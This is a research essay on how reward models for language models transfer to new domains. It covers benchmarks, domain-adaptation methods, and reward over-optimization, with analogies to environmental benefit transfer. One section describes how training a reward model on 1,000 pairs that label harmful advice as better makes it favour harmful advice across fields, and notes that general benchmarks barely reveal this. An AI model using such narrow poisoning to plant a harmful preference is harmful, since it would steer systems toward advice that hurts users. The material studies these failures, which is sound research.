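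Only the last stage of CodeScaler's training was limited to code, although Zhu and colleagues describe the model as trained only on code. They started from Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a general reward model that already scored 80.6% on chat. The result shows that further training on code didn't damage a general reward model and even improved it slightly, but not that code preferences alone can teach a model to judge conversation. AceCodeRM-7B, another team's reward model for code, scored only 66.7% on chat, although the two models differ in other ways.

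The improvement is probably real, since it appeared at all three sizes that Zhu and colleagues tried, and mathematics improved more than code at each one. Accuracy rose by 4.8 points on the benchmark's hard pairs and by 0.7 on the easy ones. RM-Bench partly tests whether a model resists being swayed by style. The code pairs may have taught CodeScaler to rely less on style, because both programs usually came from the same language model and differed mainly in whether they worked. If so, the improvement came from weakening an existing reliance on style and didn't require a new preference to transfer.

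### When the taste changes

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) is a test that holds quality roughly constant and changes what the reader wants. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four responses that differed in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. A model then wrote four prompts, each of which made a different response the right one. For a question about armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation to use with teenagers at a community safety workshop.

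Of the 24 set-ups that Zhou and Li tested, none got more than 70.0% of pairs right. The best picked the right response from four options 49.3% of the time. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the reward model behind CodeScaler, came within 0.2 points of that. When Zhou and Li rephrased a prompt twice without changing its meaning, this model ranked the four responses the same way for all three versions only 58% of the time.

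RMGAP is easier than a real change of population in one respect, because the prompt describes the preference to be met. A reward model that used this description well enough could get every pair right. When patients and doctors type identical questions, the prompt doesn't show how their preferences differ.

In that case, even a reward model that reads the text perfectly will make errors. Suppose two groups disagree about 30% of pairs. A reward model that sees only the prompt and responses gives one ranking for each pair, so wherever the groups disagree, it is right for one and wrong for the other. Its average accuracy across the two groups can't exceed 85%, and if it is perfect for the first group, it is only 70% accurate for the second. Ben-David and colleagues' λ is therefore at least 0.30 here, and more data from the first group can't reduce it.

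RMGAP provides little evidence about countries or languages. It is entirely in English, language models wrote all of its prompts and responses, and it leaves out cultural background. Zhou and Li note that an earlier benchmark of creative writing across cultures still applies one fixed standard of quality.

### Why correctness carries over better than taste

Moving a correctness scorer from algebra to physics is mostly covariate shift, because any competent judge would give a wrong step the same label. The scorer may still fail because it lacks knowledge of the subject, as in law, or because it has learned a shortcut, as with the step scorers. A larger language model or more varied data can help with both problems. For helpfulness and style, the right label for the same response can depend on who reads it, and better source data won't fix that.

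Differences in what was being judged explain much of the disagreement between the studies. The successful transfers, from mathematics to physics and code and from code to mathematics, all concern correctness. The largest losses in Le and colleagues' tests were for helpfulness, which leaves more room for annotators and their instructions to differ. But performance on chat also improved after the code training, and harmlessness transferred fairly well, so the division isn't clean.

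Shared style cues can make a transfer look successful when the model has learned little of the preference. The preferred response is longer in 56 to 59% of pairs in all three helpfulness datasets, but in only 34 to 43% of pairs in the harmlessness datasets. Always choosing the longer response would score about 59% on Anthropic Helpful. The two models trained on HelpSteer3 scored 61.0% and 58.4% there, so they may have carried over little more than a preference for longer responses. That preference would lower the score of a model trained on helpfulness and tested on harmlessness.

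Similar cues appear in the correctness tests. Chen and colleagues found that their mathematics-trained scorer gave higher scores to solutions in which the language model stopped to reconsider. That cue is useful if models that reconsider are right more often, but it doesn't check whether the program is correct. The wrong programs that CodeScaler ranked first were 28% longer than the correct ones it ranked first, and it also undervalued short correct answers. Cues like these transfer well to domains that share them, so a test on a similar dataset can't distinguish reliance on them from sound judgement.

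### A thousand pairs of bad advice

The reward model that Zhu and colleagues improved with code can also learn a bad preference from very little data. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) further trained that model and a Llama-based relative, whose developers had used 26 million preference pairs, each on just 1,000 pairs from either medicine or finance. Each pair contained sound advice and plausible but harmful advice, with the harmful advice marked as better.

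The next test used 799 new pairs across eight fields of advice. Before the extra training, the Llama-based model never scored the harmful response higher. After training on medical pairs, it scored the harmful response higher in 86% of pairs from the seven other fields, and after training on financial pairs, in 97%. After the medical training, the rate was 100% for pairs about home safety but only 55% for those about relationships.

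Different language models wrote the training and test pairs, so the reward model is less likely to have merely learned one language model's quirks. Puri and Prakash also trained a control on 1,000 medical pairs in which both responses were sound and the more polite one was marked as better. The control scored the harmful response higher in 9.5% of test pairs. Narrow training therefore did some damage even without harmful content, but most of the reversal came from the harmful content.

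Scores on RewardBench 2, a general benchmark for reward models, did little to reveal the problem. The Llama-based model's overall score fell from 83.8% to 79.0% after the financial training and to 78.5% after the medical training. Both versions still scored higher than the original Qwen-based model (77.9%), so a developer who chose between these reward models by overall score would have picked one that favours harmful advice.

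The safety score was a clearer signal. It fell from 96.3% to 85.3% after the medical training, so the error rate roughly quadrupled. But it fell by only 6.6 points after the financial training, which did more harm on the advice pairs. The benchmark's safety questions presumably test something other than bad advice, and reversing one preference can't lower an average much if few of its pairs depend on that preference.

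### How so little data can reverse a preference

Puri and Prakash looked for an explanation in the models' internal representations. A reward model turns each response into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and calculates the score from the vector's direction and length. In the original Llama-based model, the directions for sound and harmful responses were about 28 degrees apart. After any of the narrow training runs, including the one for politeness, they were only about 4 degrees apart.

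The scores moved closer together as a result. Sound advice originally outscored harmful advice by an average of 37 points. The gap was 3 points in the politeness control, and in the medical run harmful advice outscored sound advice by 2.6 points. The harmful training therefore had to move the gap less than 6 points further than the control did to reverse the ranking, a small change compared with the original 37.

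The spread around these averages accounts for how many pairs changed order. In both the control and the medical run, the gap has a standard deviation of about 2.3 points. If the gaps are normally distributed, the harmful response should score higher in about 9% of pairs in the control and 88% in the medical run, close to the 9.5% and 87.6% that Puri and Prakash observed across all eight fields.

The developer of a reward model could therefore check whether scores are moving closer together. This would show that narrow training had left the ranking fragile, but not which way the ranking had shifted, because the control's scores converged just as much.

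A preference for harmful advice seems to spread easily to other requests for advice, but much less to other kinds of conversation. Puri and Prakash built another 800 pairs around eight open-ended questions from earlier research. The harmful response scored higher in 17% of these pairs after the medical training and 37% after the financial training. The rates were 69% and 90% for a question about a husband, but 0% and 3% for one about historical figures.

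The researchers also trained ordinary language models on the same 1,000 pairs. The most affected one favoured the harmful response in 71% of the advice pairs, up from 25% before training. Reward models seem more vulnerable, although the comparison isn't exact. Language models don't produce a score, so the researchers had to use the probability the model assigned to each response.

### Choosing a source before any labels exist

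A developer with several reward models and no target labels would want to predict which will transfer best. Le and colleagues' results allow a small test of some simple rules for choosing. Each of the six target datasets has two possible sources with the same aim, and the published accuracies show which was better. The table shows how often each rule would have picked the better source.

| Rule for choosing the source | Llama | Qwen |
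|---|---|---|
| Higher accuracy on its own test set | 4 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| More training pairs | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Preferred responses closer in length to the target's | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Prompts closer in length to the target's | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

Accuracy in the source domain was hardly better than chance at predicting which model would transfer better. Helpfulness models trained on HelpSteer3 were the most accurate on their own test set, but HelpSteer3 was the worse source for Anthropic Helpful. Results were similar in the lottery experiments.

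Matching sources to targets by the length of their preferred responses did much better. It would have raised average accuracy by about 1.9 points over choosing at random, out of a possible 2.2. It failed only when the Qwen model was transferred to UltraFeedback, where Anthropic Helpful was the better source even though its preferred responses are only a fifth as long.

This evidence is thin because a rule that chose at random would get at least five of six right about 11% of the time, and the two language models share the same datasets, so they aren't independent tests. Length probably reflects other differences, such as whether the data consist of short conversations or long documents. The source that Le and colleagues cite for RAIL also describes work with an Anthropic dataset, so RAIL and Anthropic Harmless may share more than a similar length. A developer also can't compare the lengths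 of preferred responses without knowing which responses people in the target domain prefer. Comparing prompt lengths requires no labels and worked equally well.

Lee and colleagues tested length differently. For each of their 14 subjects, they measured how far the lengths of the training solutions differed from those of the test solutions, and compared this with how much the scorer improved on majority voting. For the step scorer that writes critiques, the correlation was −0.625, so the improvement tended to be smaller when the lengths differed more. For the other three kinds of scorer, it was between 0.05 and 0.35. The researchers' filtering had removed many long solutions from the critique-writing scorer's training data, which gave it a particular reason to struggle with them. Here too, similarity mattered when it concerned something that affected the scores, much as housing density mattered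 for some values in Rhode Island and not for others.

The original model's confidence may help predict how far a bad preference will spread. In Puri and Prakash's data, harmful training had the least effect in the fields where the original model had separated sound from harmful advice by the widest margin. The correlation across the seven other fields was about 0.7 for both the medical and financial runs. With only seven fields in each run, neither correlation is statistically significant on its own.

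Three datasets are also too few to forecast the error on a fourth. By Andrews and colleagues' formula, the chance that the fourth error stays below the largest observed so far is only guaranteed to be at least 50%, even if the fourth dataset is drawn at random from the same population as the others. With 14 subjects, the guaranteed chance for a new subject rises to 87%. But a subject that lacks preference data because only specialists can judge the answers is probably not a random draw.

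## Adapting a reward model without labels from the new domain

Even the best available source usually differs from the target domain, and several research teams have tried to narrow this gap by changing the reward model. The target domain often has plenty of prompts and responses that nobody has judged. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) uses this unlabelled text in a method called DIAL, which trains a reward model to represent both domains in the same way.

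### Making two domains look alike

DIAL adds a second output to the reward model, called the critic, which uses the language model's vector for each response to try to tell the two domains apart. The critic learns to give high values to source text and low values to target text. The language model then adjusts its vectors to shrink that difference, while also learning to rank the labelled source pairs. It minimizes the sum of the usual preference loss on those pairs and a domain loss:

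domain loss = average critic value for source text − average critic value for target text

A penalty stops the critic's values from changing too steeply between nearby vectors. With that limit, the largest possible difference between the critic's average values for the source and target vectors is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance the source vectors would have to move to land on the target vectors. If the source vectors are at 0 and 1 on a line and the target vectors at 3 and 4, the distance is 3.

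Wu and Choudhury ran four tests with Gemma-2b, a small language model. The last column of the table shows what share of the gap between source labels and target labels DIAL closed.

| Test | Source labels only | DIAL | Target labels | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Korean, Thai and Chinese (accuracy) | 0.621 | 0.661 | 0.659 | All |
| Clean to noisy text (accuracy) | 0.671 | 0.703 | 0.727 | 57% |
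| Ten labelled pairs to a full dataset (accuracy) | 0.845 | 0.920 | 0.999 | 49% |
| Short arguments to long essays (rank correlation) | 0.508 | 0.556 | 0.855 | 14% |

The first three tests rule out conditional shift by design. In the first, the researchers machine-translated answers from three Reddit forums. In the second, they had a language model rewrite the source posts in formal English and used the originals as the target. Neither step changes which answer Reddit users preferred. In the third, the ten labelled pairs came from the same safety dataset as the test pairs. The unlabelled text in the first two tests also seems to include the same posts as the labelled text, in another language or style, which would make the domains unusually easy to match.

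Only the essay test moves between judgements of different things, from ratings of 10-to-100-word fragments of student arguments to ratings of whole essays. DIAL closed only a seventh of the gap. A simpler method, which also trained the model to write the preferred source answers, reached a slightly higher correlation of 0.562, but the difference is well within the variation between runs. Essays are also much longer than fragments, so conditional shift may not be the only reason for the weak result.

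### Why matching can't reveal a preference

Wu and Choudhury also prove a limit on the error in the target domain:

target error ≤ source error + (K/2)·W

W is the Wasserstein distance between the domains, and K limits how fast the reward model's score can change as the text changes. The bound resembles Ben-David and colleagues' but omits λ, the combined error of the best single model on the two domains, because the proof assumes that one true reward applies in both domains, which is false under conditional shift.

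Suppose half of the responses in each domain are short and half are long. The programmers who labelled the source pairs prefer short answers, but patients in the target domain prefer long ones. DIAL could match short answers with short answers, which would put every target pair that differs in length in the wrong order. It could also match short programming answers with long medical ones, which would put all of those pairs in the right order. Both matches give zero domain loss and fit the source labels perfectly. In practice, training would probably find the first match, because a pretrained language model already represents short answers similarly in both domains.

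Matching can go wrong even when preferences are the same. The W in the bound is a distance between the texts, which training can't change. DIAL instead reduces the distance between their vectors, possibly by merging responses that people would judge differently. Wu and Choudhury give the example of a model that learns to pick the odd item out of a list. If the source lists contain fruit and one vegetable, the model may learn to pick whatever isn't fruit, which is wrong for a list of vegetables and one fruit. In their tests on 20 pairings of five kinds of food, DIAL was more accurate than source-only training every time, but its average accuracy was still only 56%, compared with 32% for source-only training and 20% for guessing.

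Another way to use unlabelled prompts is to create synthetic labels for them. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) describes a procedure in which a larger language model answers each target prompt, and the developer marks its answer as better than the one already in the dataset. This produces preference pairs for the target domain, but it assumes that people there would always prefer the larger model's answer.

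### Staying close to the pretrained model

ANCHOR, the method that Le and colleagues propose, uses no target text at all. They suspect that a pretrained language model already represents many of the qualities that people value, and that training on a single dataset replaces some of this with features peculiar to that dataset. ANCHOR therefore keeps a frozen copy of the original model and penalizes the reward model for moving away from it:

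loss = preference loss + c × (average squared difference between the two models' vectors for the responses)

They set c to 0.0001 after larger values restricted the model too much. The idea resembles Bateman and colleagues' advice to leave local variables out of a value function, since both fit the source somewhat less closely to try to improve transfer.

Le and colleagues compared ANCHOR with three other ways of training a large model on labels from a small one. ANCHOR was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons. That count overstates how well it transferred, because 12 of the comparisons measure accuracy on the source dataset and the other 48 count each transfer twice, once with a deduction for any accuracy lost on the source. On accuracy alone, ANCHOR came closest to a target-trained model in 11 of 24 transfers (with ties split), compared with the 6 expected by chance.

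On average, ANCHOR reduced the gap to a model trained on the target dataset from 6.4 points to 5.5. With the original labels, the gap was 5.2 points, so ANCHOR mostly limited the damage from poor labels and left the loss from changing datasets in place.

In one transfer, ANCHOR did worse than both ordinary training and the small model that had supplied the labels. With ANCHOR, the Qwen model trained on HelpSteer3 ranked 56.8% of Anthropic Helpful pairs correctly, compared with 59.4% for each of the other two. Always choosing the longer response would have done slightly better than ANCHOR. Changing the strength of the penalty or the layer it applied to didn't solve the problem.

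Simpler restrictions on training give part of the benefit. In the setting that Le and colleagues used to choose c, stopping training early achieved about 40% of ANCHOR's average improvement on new datasets, and penalizing changes to the model's parameters achieved about 70%. ANCHOR added about 14% to training time in one run but requires no extra computation once the model is in use.

### Separate qualities, new weights

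An attribute-based score, the closest counterpart to a value function, lets the developer change the weights for a new domain. A simple one might be:

score = w₁·accuracy + w₂·thoroughness + w₃·brevity

Suppose programmers' preferences imply weights of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, while patients' preferences imply 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. With invented ratings out of 10, the two sets of weights give opposite rankings:

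| Response | Accuracy | Thoroughness | Brevity | Score for programmers | Score for patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer | 8 | 9 | 3 | 6.1 | 7.9 |
| Short answer | 8 | 5 | 9 | 8.1 | 6.9 |

A developer who rates medical answers but keeps the programmers' weights is doing function transfer, and picks the wrong answer. Unlike function transfer, changing the weights can correct for conditional shift, but someone has to know the new weights, and the ratings have to include whatever patients care about. If patients also want reassurance and nobody rates answers for it, no choice of weights will fully capture their preferences, just as no adjustment could account for the unrecorded waterfall.

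The model also has to detect each quality. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a simple classifier could read six qualities from reward models' vectors. For RM-Mistral-7B, the classifier distinguished correct from incorrect responses 74.5% of the time, 12 points better than for an ordinary Mistral model of the same size. It distinguished harmful from harmless responses only 67.3% of the time, about a point worse than for the ordinary model. The paper also found that reward models often have difficulty capturing several qualities at once. Training on overall preferences evidently doesn't guarantee a usable rating for each quality.

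Training a reward model on ratings as well as preferences may help it in a new domain. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) trains a model on ordinary preference pairs and on a second dataset that rates several qualities separately. The model scored 83.2% on HHH-Alignment, a benchmark outside its training data, compared with 79.6% for the next best method. Nobody had to choose new weights for the benchmark, so the improvement seems to come from better representations of the responses.

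### Criteria written in words

A developer can describe in words what makes a good response in the target domain, instead of setting numerical weights. In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model that takes a written principle as input, such as a request for concise language without jargon, along with the prompt and the responses. They built a benchmark from 50 principles and 1,002 rankings of responses to test such models. Existing reward models generalized poorly to these principles, while theirs adapted to new ones without retraining.

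The test assumes that the developer already has the right principle. Four language models judged how well each response followed the principle, and two people then checked the rankings and kept only those they both accepted. The test therefore shows whether a reward model can apply a stated preference. A hospital that doesn't know what its patients prefer would still have to find out. Using the wrong principle would be like using the wrong slope in a value function.

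A criterion that works well in one domain can be wrong for another. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) studies training in which a language model is rewarded for each checklist item its answer satisfies. Ordinary checklist training made a 4-billion-parameter model cover more of the required items, but its score for appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. A revised scheme that discourages such overreach raised the score to 36.8. The revised scheme also had the best average on seven other benchmarks, 1.3 points above ordinary checklist training, but it did worse on ResearchQA, a benchmark where breadth is the goal.

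Other models, called generative reward models, write their own criteria or reasons before giving their verdict as text. *GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) trained a generative model and an ordinary scoring model on the same preferences. The scoring model was more accurate on new pairs from the same dataset, but the generative model was more accurate on RewardBench, a different benchmark. As in the lottery experiments, the more accurate method in the source domain was the wrong one to choose for the new domain.

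Wang and colleagues then added a stage of training without preference labels, in which the model learns to write two responses to each prompt. With this stage and a technique that discourages overconfident predictions, the model scored 5.1 points higher on RewardBench than a plain generative model and 11.0 higher than an ordinary scoring model.

A generative model can also look things up, which might help in subjects such as law, where reward models seem to lack knowledge. *OpenReward* (2025) trained a model on only 27,000 examples to check long answers against retrieved evidence. The model clearly beat two other generative models, RM-R1 and JudgeLRM-7B, on benchmarks outside its training data.

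Written criteria don't always beat numerical ones, though. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RIGHTDIFF*, compared many reward models on RewardBench and RM-Bench. ArmoRM, which rates separate qualities and weights them according to the prompt, averaged 79.1%. Three models that write their own checklists averaged between 72.2% and 76.3%. The new model, RIGHTDIFF, lists the differences between the two responses, then writes criteria for that pair. It averaged 81.1%. Two of the three checklist models beat ArmoRM on RM-Bench, so ArmoRM's lead over those two came entirely from RewardBench. Both benchmarks cover familiar subjects such as chat, mathematics and code, so they are only indirect evidence about a new domain.

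The reasons a model gives may also have little to do with its choice. When the researchers rewarded their model only for picking the right response, the share of correct verdicts based on the wrong reasons rose from 11.5% to 21.6%. Accuracy rose by 1.2 points on RewardBench but fell by 1.7 on RM-Bench, whose examples use style to mislead models. When the researchers also rewarded the model for finding the right differences between responses, the share with wrong reasons fell to 5.1%. A developer who looked only at accuracy in the source domain could easily miss this problem.

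### Training on many domains

A developer can also train a reward model on many domains, much as a meta-regression draws on many studies. An early attempt came from Jia (2024), in *Generalizing Reward Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Preference Learning*, who used meta-learning, which practises the act of transferring during training. For each training domain, the method works as follows:

1. Train a language model on example answers from the domain, giving more weight to answers that the reward model scores highly.
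2. Check whether the language model now finds the answers that people preferred more probable than the ones they rejected.
3. Adjust the reward model to improve the result of step 2.

In a new domain, the developer does only step 1, which needs example answers but no comparisons. Jia tested this on 22 domains left out of training: four types of Amazon review and 18 Reddit topics. The resulting language models ranked 86% of review pairs and 75% of Reddit pairs correctly.

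Meta-learning also did better than pooling the training domains. GPT-4 compared the language model's answers on the 18 Reddit topics with the answers that people had preferred. The model won 67% of the time on average with meta-learning, 60% with a reward model trained on the pooled preferences, and 55% with no reward model. But Jia chose the held-out topics at random from a single website with the same kind of votes throughout. This makes the domains close to exchangeable, which Andrews and colleagues' forecasts require. A hospital or law firm would have no assurance that its own domain was exchangeable with the training domains.

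Mixing domains can also do harm. *RM-OPD* (2026) trained generative reward models in three domains and tested them on chat and writing, which were not among the three. Training on a mixture of the three domains reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary chat pairs from 59.4% to 58.1%. The paper instead proposes training a specialist for each domain, then training a single model to imitate the relevant specialist, word by word, on text the single model generates. That model scored 61.0% on chat. It also beat the mixture by 5.3 points on creative writing and 6.8 on professional content, although its accuracy on both was only about 52 to 53%. VersaPRM's mixture of subjects had helped, even in mathematics, so the effect of mixing evidently depends on the training method and on which domains are mixed.

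### What a few target labels buy

A small number of labels from the target domain can help more than any of these methods, at least for simple preferences. In the third DIAL test, ten labelled safety pairs were enough to reach 84.5% accuracy. Adding 130,000 unlabelled examples raised this to 92.0%, though the result ranged from 85 to 97% depending on which ten pairs the researchers drew. Safe and unsafe answers are unusually easy to tell apart in this dataset, since a model trained on all the labels got 99.9% right. Learning preferences about helpfulness or style would probably take many more labels.

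Wang and colleagues found that 3,000 labels did about as well as 92,000 when they adapted their general reward model to summarizing text. That is well above a few hundred labels, but still far cheaper than starting again.

Fewer labels may be enough if the developer keeps the qualities fixed and estimates only their weights. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) first learns a set of features from many people's preferences. For a new person, it keeps the features and estimates new weights w from

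P(i over j) = σ(w·(f_i − f_j))

where f_i and f_j are the features of the two responses. A few dozen ranked pairs were enough to adapt the model to somebody new. The method concerns new users rather than new domains, but the same calculation would work for a domain if the features covered what people there care about.

Showing a model labelled pairs without fitting any weights may not work. In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026), models had to infer the preferences of a new type of simulated person from examples. They failed when the examples included only the person's choices, but succeeded when the examples also included how long each choice took. A quick choice presumably signals a strong preference, which a yes-or-no label doesn't show. Annotation software could record these times with almost no extra work.

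A few hundred labels can also help a developer choose between existing reward models. Suppose two models disagree on 30% of target pairs and the better one is right on 60% of those, which makes it 6 points more accurate overall. With 50 labelled pairs, the developer would pick the better model about 78% of the time, and with 200 pairs about 94%. In Le and colleagues' tests, always picking the better source scored 2.2 points higher than picking at random, while ANCHOR scored 0.9 points higher than ordinary training on a small model's labels. At Lambert's prices, 200 ordinary comparisons would cost from about $200 to $2,000 or more, although doctors and lawyers would charge more.

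## What the valuation evidence implies for a domain with no preference data

Health economists have already considered applying benefit transfer methods to health preferences. At a November 2021 conference in Copenhagen, Marsh, Roudijk and colleagues held a forum called *When and How Can Health-Preference Measures Be Transferred Between Contexts?* They discussed reusing the preferences of one group of patients, or one country's public, when there is too little time or money for a new survey. Part of their evidence came from the EQ-5D-5L, a standard health questionnaire for which 24 countries had their own sets of values. The forum was a discussion and did not report a new test.

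Nobody seems to have had the same discussion about reward models. Four lessons from valuation look useful to a developer with no labels: expecting errors to vary widely, adjusting only for differences whose effect is known to be shared across domains, drawing on several sources, and measuring similarity on what drives the judgment. Tests of reward models support the lessons about errors and similarity, but give mixed results on pooling sources. The advice about adjustment is untested for reward models.

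### Expect a wide spread of errors

Tests by Le and colleagues support this lesson. When the models had the original labels, changing datasets reduced accuracy by an average of 5.2 points. But a developer who planned for that average loss would have been off by more than 3 points in 14 of the 24 transfers. Accuracy fell by more than 10 points in five transfers and rose in four.

Reward models also vary widely in accuracy within a single new domain. *LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,331 pairs of answers to Chinese legal tasks, from reciting a statute to drafting an indictment. People with legal expertise checked which answer in each pair was better. Existing reward models ranked between 62.6% and 78.3% of the pairs correctly.

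The worst transfer errors are less extreme for reward models than in valuation, where one transferred value was 76 times too high. A reward model that has learned nothing useful still gets about half of the pairs right. A model does much worse than that only if it has learned the opposite preference, as the models trained on harmful advice did.

### Adjust only for effects that both domains share

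This lesson is untested. To test it directly, a developer would take a score built from separate qualities, change the weights using only what they knew beforehand, and check whether the new score worked better than the old one.

Some indirect evidence comes from Huang and colleagues, who asked five general language models to write criteria for each legal question before judging the answers. Accuracy changed by at most 1.3 points for four models and fell by 8.8 points for the fifth. The criteria may have been too generic, stressing qualities such as clarity and completeness. When they instead gave the models a correct reference answer, all five improved, by 2.8 to 8.3 points.

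Guessing what matters in law achieved little, while facts about the particular question helped. That fits the lesson, but it doesn't test adjusting for a shared effect, because a reference answer is information from the target domain.

### Draw on several sources

Mixing domains helped in VersaPRM but did slight harm in RM-OPD. Huang and colleagues trained reward models on 6,000 legal pairs from one source, then on 39,000 pairs after adding questions from judicial exams. Accuracy rose by 2.8 to 7.0 points in three of four comparisons and fell by 0.5 points in the other. But the second set was more than six times as large, so the gains may have come from quantity rather than variety.

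In valuation, pooling mainly protected analysts who didn't know which source was best. A fair test for reward models would compare a mixture with a single source chosen at random, using the same number of labels for each. Until somebody runs that test, using several sources is a reasonable way to guard against picking a poor one, but a developer shouldn't count on it to improve accuracy.

### Measure similarity on what drives the judgment

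The evidence supports this lesson, but it comes from only a few tests. Scorers trained on mathematics helped in other subjects that need long chains of deduction, and prompt length predicted well which source would work better.

A shared subject is a poorer guide. LegalOne-8B is a language model built for legal work, and Qwen3-8B is a general model of about the same size. The table compares their accuracy on LegalRewardBench without extended reasoning.

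| Kind of task | LegalOne-8B (%) | Qwen3-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the law | 83.5 | 75.5 |
| Understanding documents | 65.8 | 71.9 |
| Analysis | 80.1 | 82.5 |
| Decisions | 73.8 | 76.0 |
| Legal writing | 54.8 | 71.4 |
| All tasks | 74.7 | 76.6 |

The legal model was better at judgments that depended on knowing the law, but it was barely better than guessing on legal writing. "Legal" is therefore too broad a label for choosing a source of preference data, much as "upland farming region" was in England.

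### Errors in a value and errors in a ranking

The comparison with valuation also fails in several ways. A 40% transfer error and a 5-point loss of accuracy measure different things, and no formula converts one into the other. Pairwise accuracy also counts every wrongly ranked pair equally. Suppose two reward models each rank 80% of pairs of legal answers correctly. One makes its mistakes between answers that are almost equally good, while the other often prefers answers that give the wrong deadline for contesting an eviction. The second model's mistakes could lead a tenant to miss the deadline, but its accuracy is the same as the first's.

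Accuracy above 50% doesn't guarantee a practical benefit either. Huang and colleagues had ten models each pick the best of four answers to 100 legal questions. The more accurate models generally picked better answers, with a rank correlation of 0.98. But the gains were small. Taking a single answer without any selection scored 51.0, and the best judge raised this to 54.3. A reward model with 67% accuracy on LegalRewardBench scored 50.9, so its choices were worth nothing. (With only 100 questions, a difference of a point or so could be chance.)

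### Shifts that cancel

If every household at the policy site would pay 20 euros more than a value function predicts, the estimate is 20 euros too low, but a reward model can score every answer to a legal question 20 points too high and still rank them perfectly. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) point out in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that comparisons determine scores only up to a constant. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) adds that shifting all the scores equally can't change which response scores highest. So although the peculiarities of each site helped make rivers hard to value, a new domain's peculiarities do no harm if they affect all responses to a prompt equally.

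The same is true in training, but a change in the scale of the scores does matter. Developers usually penalize a language model for moving too far from its original behaviour. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, give the ideal result of such training:

new probability of a response ∝ original probability × e^(score/β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. In their example, a model gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. If the answers score 1 and 2 and β is 1, training raises the neutral answer's share to 23%. Adding 100 to both scores changes nothing. Doubling both scores raises the share to 45%, although the ranking is the same. A reward model whose scores are more spread out in the new domain will therefore push the language model further than the developer intended.

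A shift shared by all scores also matters when a developer compares scores across prompts. A legal-aid service might send a question to a lawyer whenever the best draft scores below 5. If every legal answer scores 2 points too high, some drafts that needed a lawyer will go straight to the client.

### What a pretrained model already knows

Unlike a value function, a reward model can draw on what a language model learned in its earlier training. In LegalRewardBench, the most accurate models were general language models prompted to pick the better answer. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, got 86.9% right, compared with 78.3% for the best existing reward model. The smallest general model got only 55.4%.

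Preference labels from the target domain sometimes helped less than choosing a better model. Qwen3-8B was right 75.7% of the time with a prompt alone. After training on the 39,000 legal preference pairs, it reached 79.0% as a generative reward model but only 73.0% as an ordinary one. The weaker Qwen2.5-7B gained 5 to 7 points from the same data.

These results probably make the best general models look better than they are. Some questions came from past exams and existing benchmarks, which the models may have seen in training. Strong commercial models also wrote a larger share of the preferred answers, so a judge that prefers their style has an advantage. Huang and colleagues also favoured tasks with fairly clear criteria. Legal knowledge helps a model recognize a correct answer, but not predict whether a frightened tenant would prefer a short answer or a thorough one.

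### Optimization finds the errors

Unlike a transferred value for a river, a reward model can become less accurate when it is used, because training moves the language model towards whatever the reward model overrates. Agencies that approve the projects with the highest estimated value face a mild version of this problem, but training searches through far more possibilities.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, measured the damage outside the training domain. They trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on medical questions, with rewards from a judge model that checked each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, this judge and a stronger one scored the trained model's answers on a separate medical benchmark. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the weaker judge's score kept rising to 72%. When they trained on science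 questions, the stronger judge's score on another benchmark fell 21.5 points from its peak.

Ignoring a random 30% of the criteria at each step reduced the fall in science to 18.0 points, and ignoring 50% reduced it to 16.4. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separate a model's answers did worse than ordinary training. The stronger judge is a language model, so its scores aren't ground truth, but a constant bias couldn't make its score fall while the other score rose.

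Optimizing a flawed score can make true quality rise and then fall, but *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites work in which quality can also improve throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. The outcome depends on whether the score's errors favour the kinds of answers that optimization produces. This can't be determined from accuracy on a fixed set of pairs, because training may produce answers unlike any in the set.

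Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. In their simplified model, the gain in true quality satisfies

gain ≤ σ·√(2·min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

M is the number of comparisons, K measures how far the language model moves from its starting point, and σ is the spread of true quality among responses. The share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt is p, which is treated as a rough measure of how well preference data carries over between prompts. Once K exceeds the logarithm, more optimization can't raise the limit and may make the answers worse.

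This suggests using less optimization in a new domain. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1, the logarithm is about 13.3. If p is only 0.01 for legal questions, it drops to 8.7, and the largest possible gain falls by about a fifth. A developer who kept K at 13.3 would be optimizing well beyond what the data supports. (Applying p to a change of domain goes beyond the original model, in which it is the same for every prompt.)

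In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the best achievable gain rose roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model, so the exact curve is uncertain, but extra data clearly brought rapidly diminishing returns. Collecting new feedback as the language model changes can slow over-optimization, but those gains also shrink with each round, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026).

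### Who labels and who is affected

The dispute over the River Kennet was about how many people to count. The people who label data for a reward model may not be the people who will use the answers, and they may never see the answers those users would prefer.

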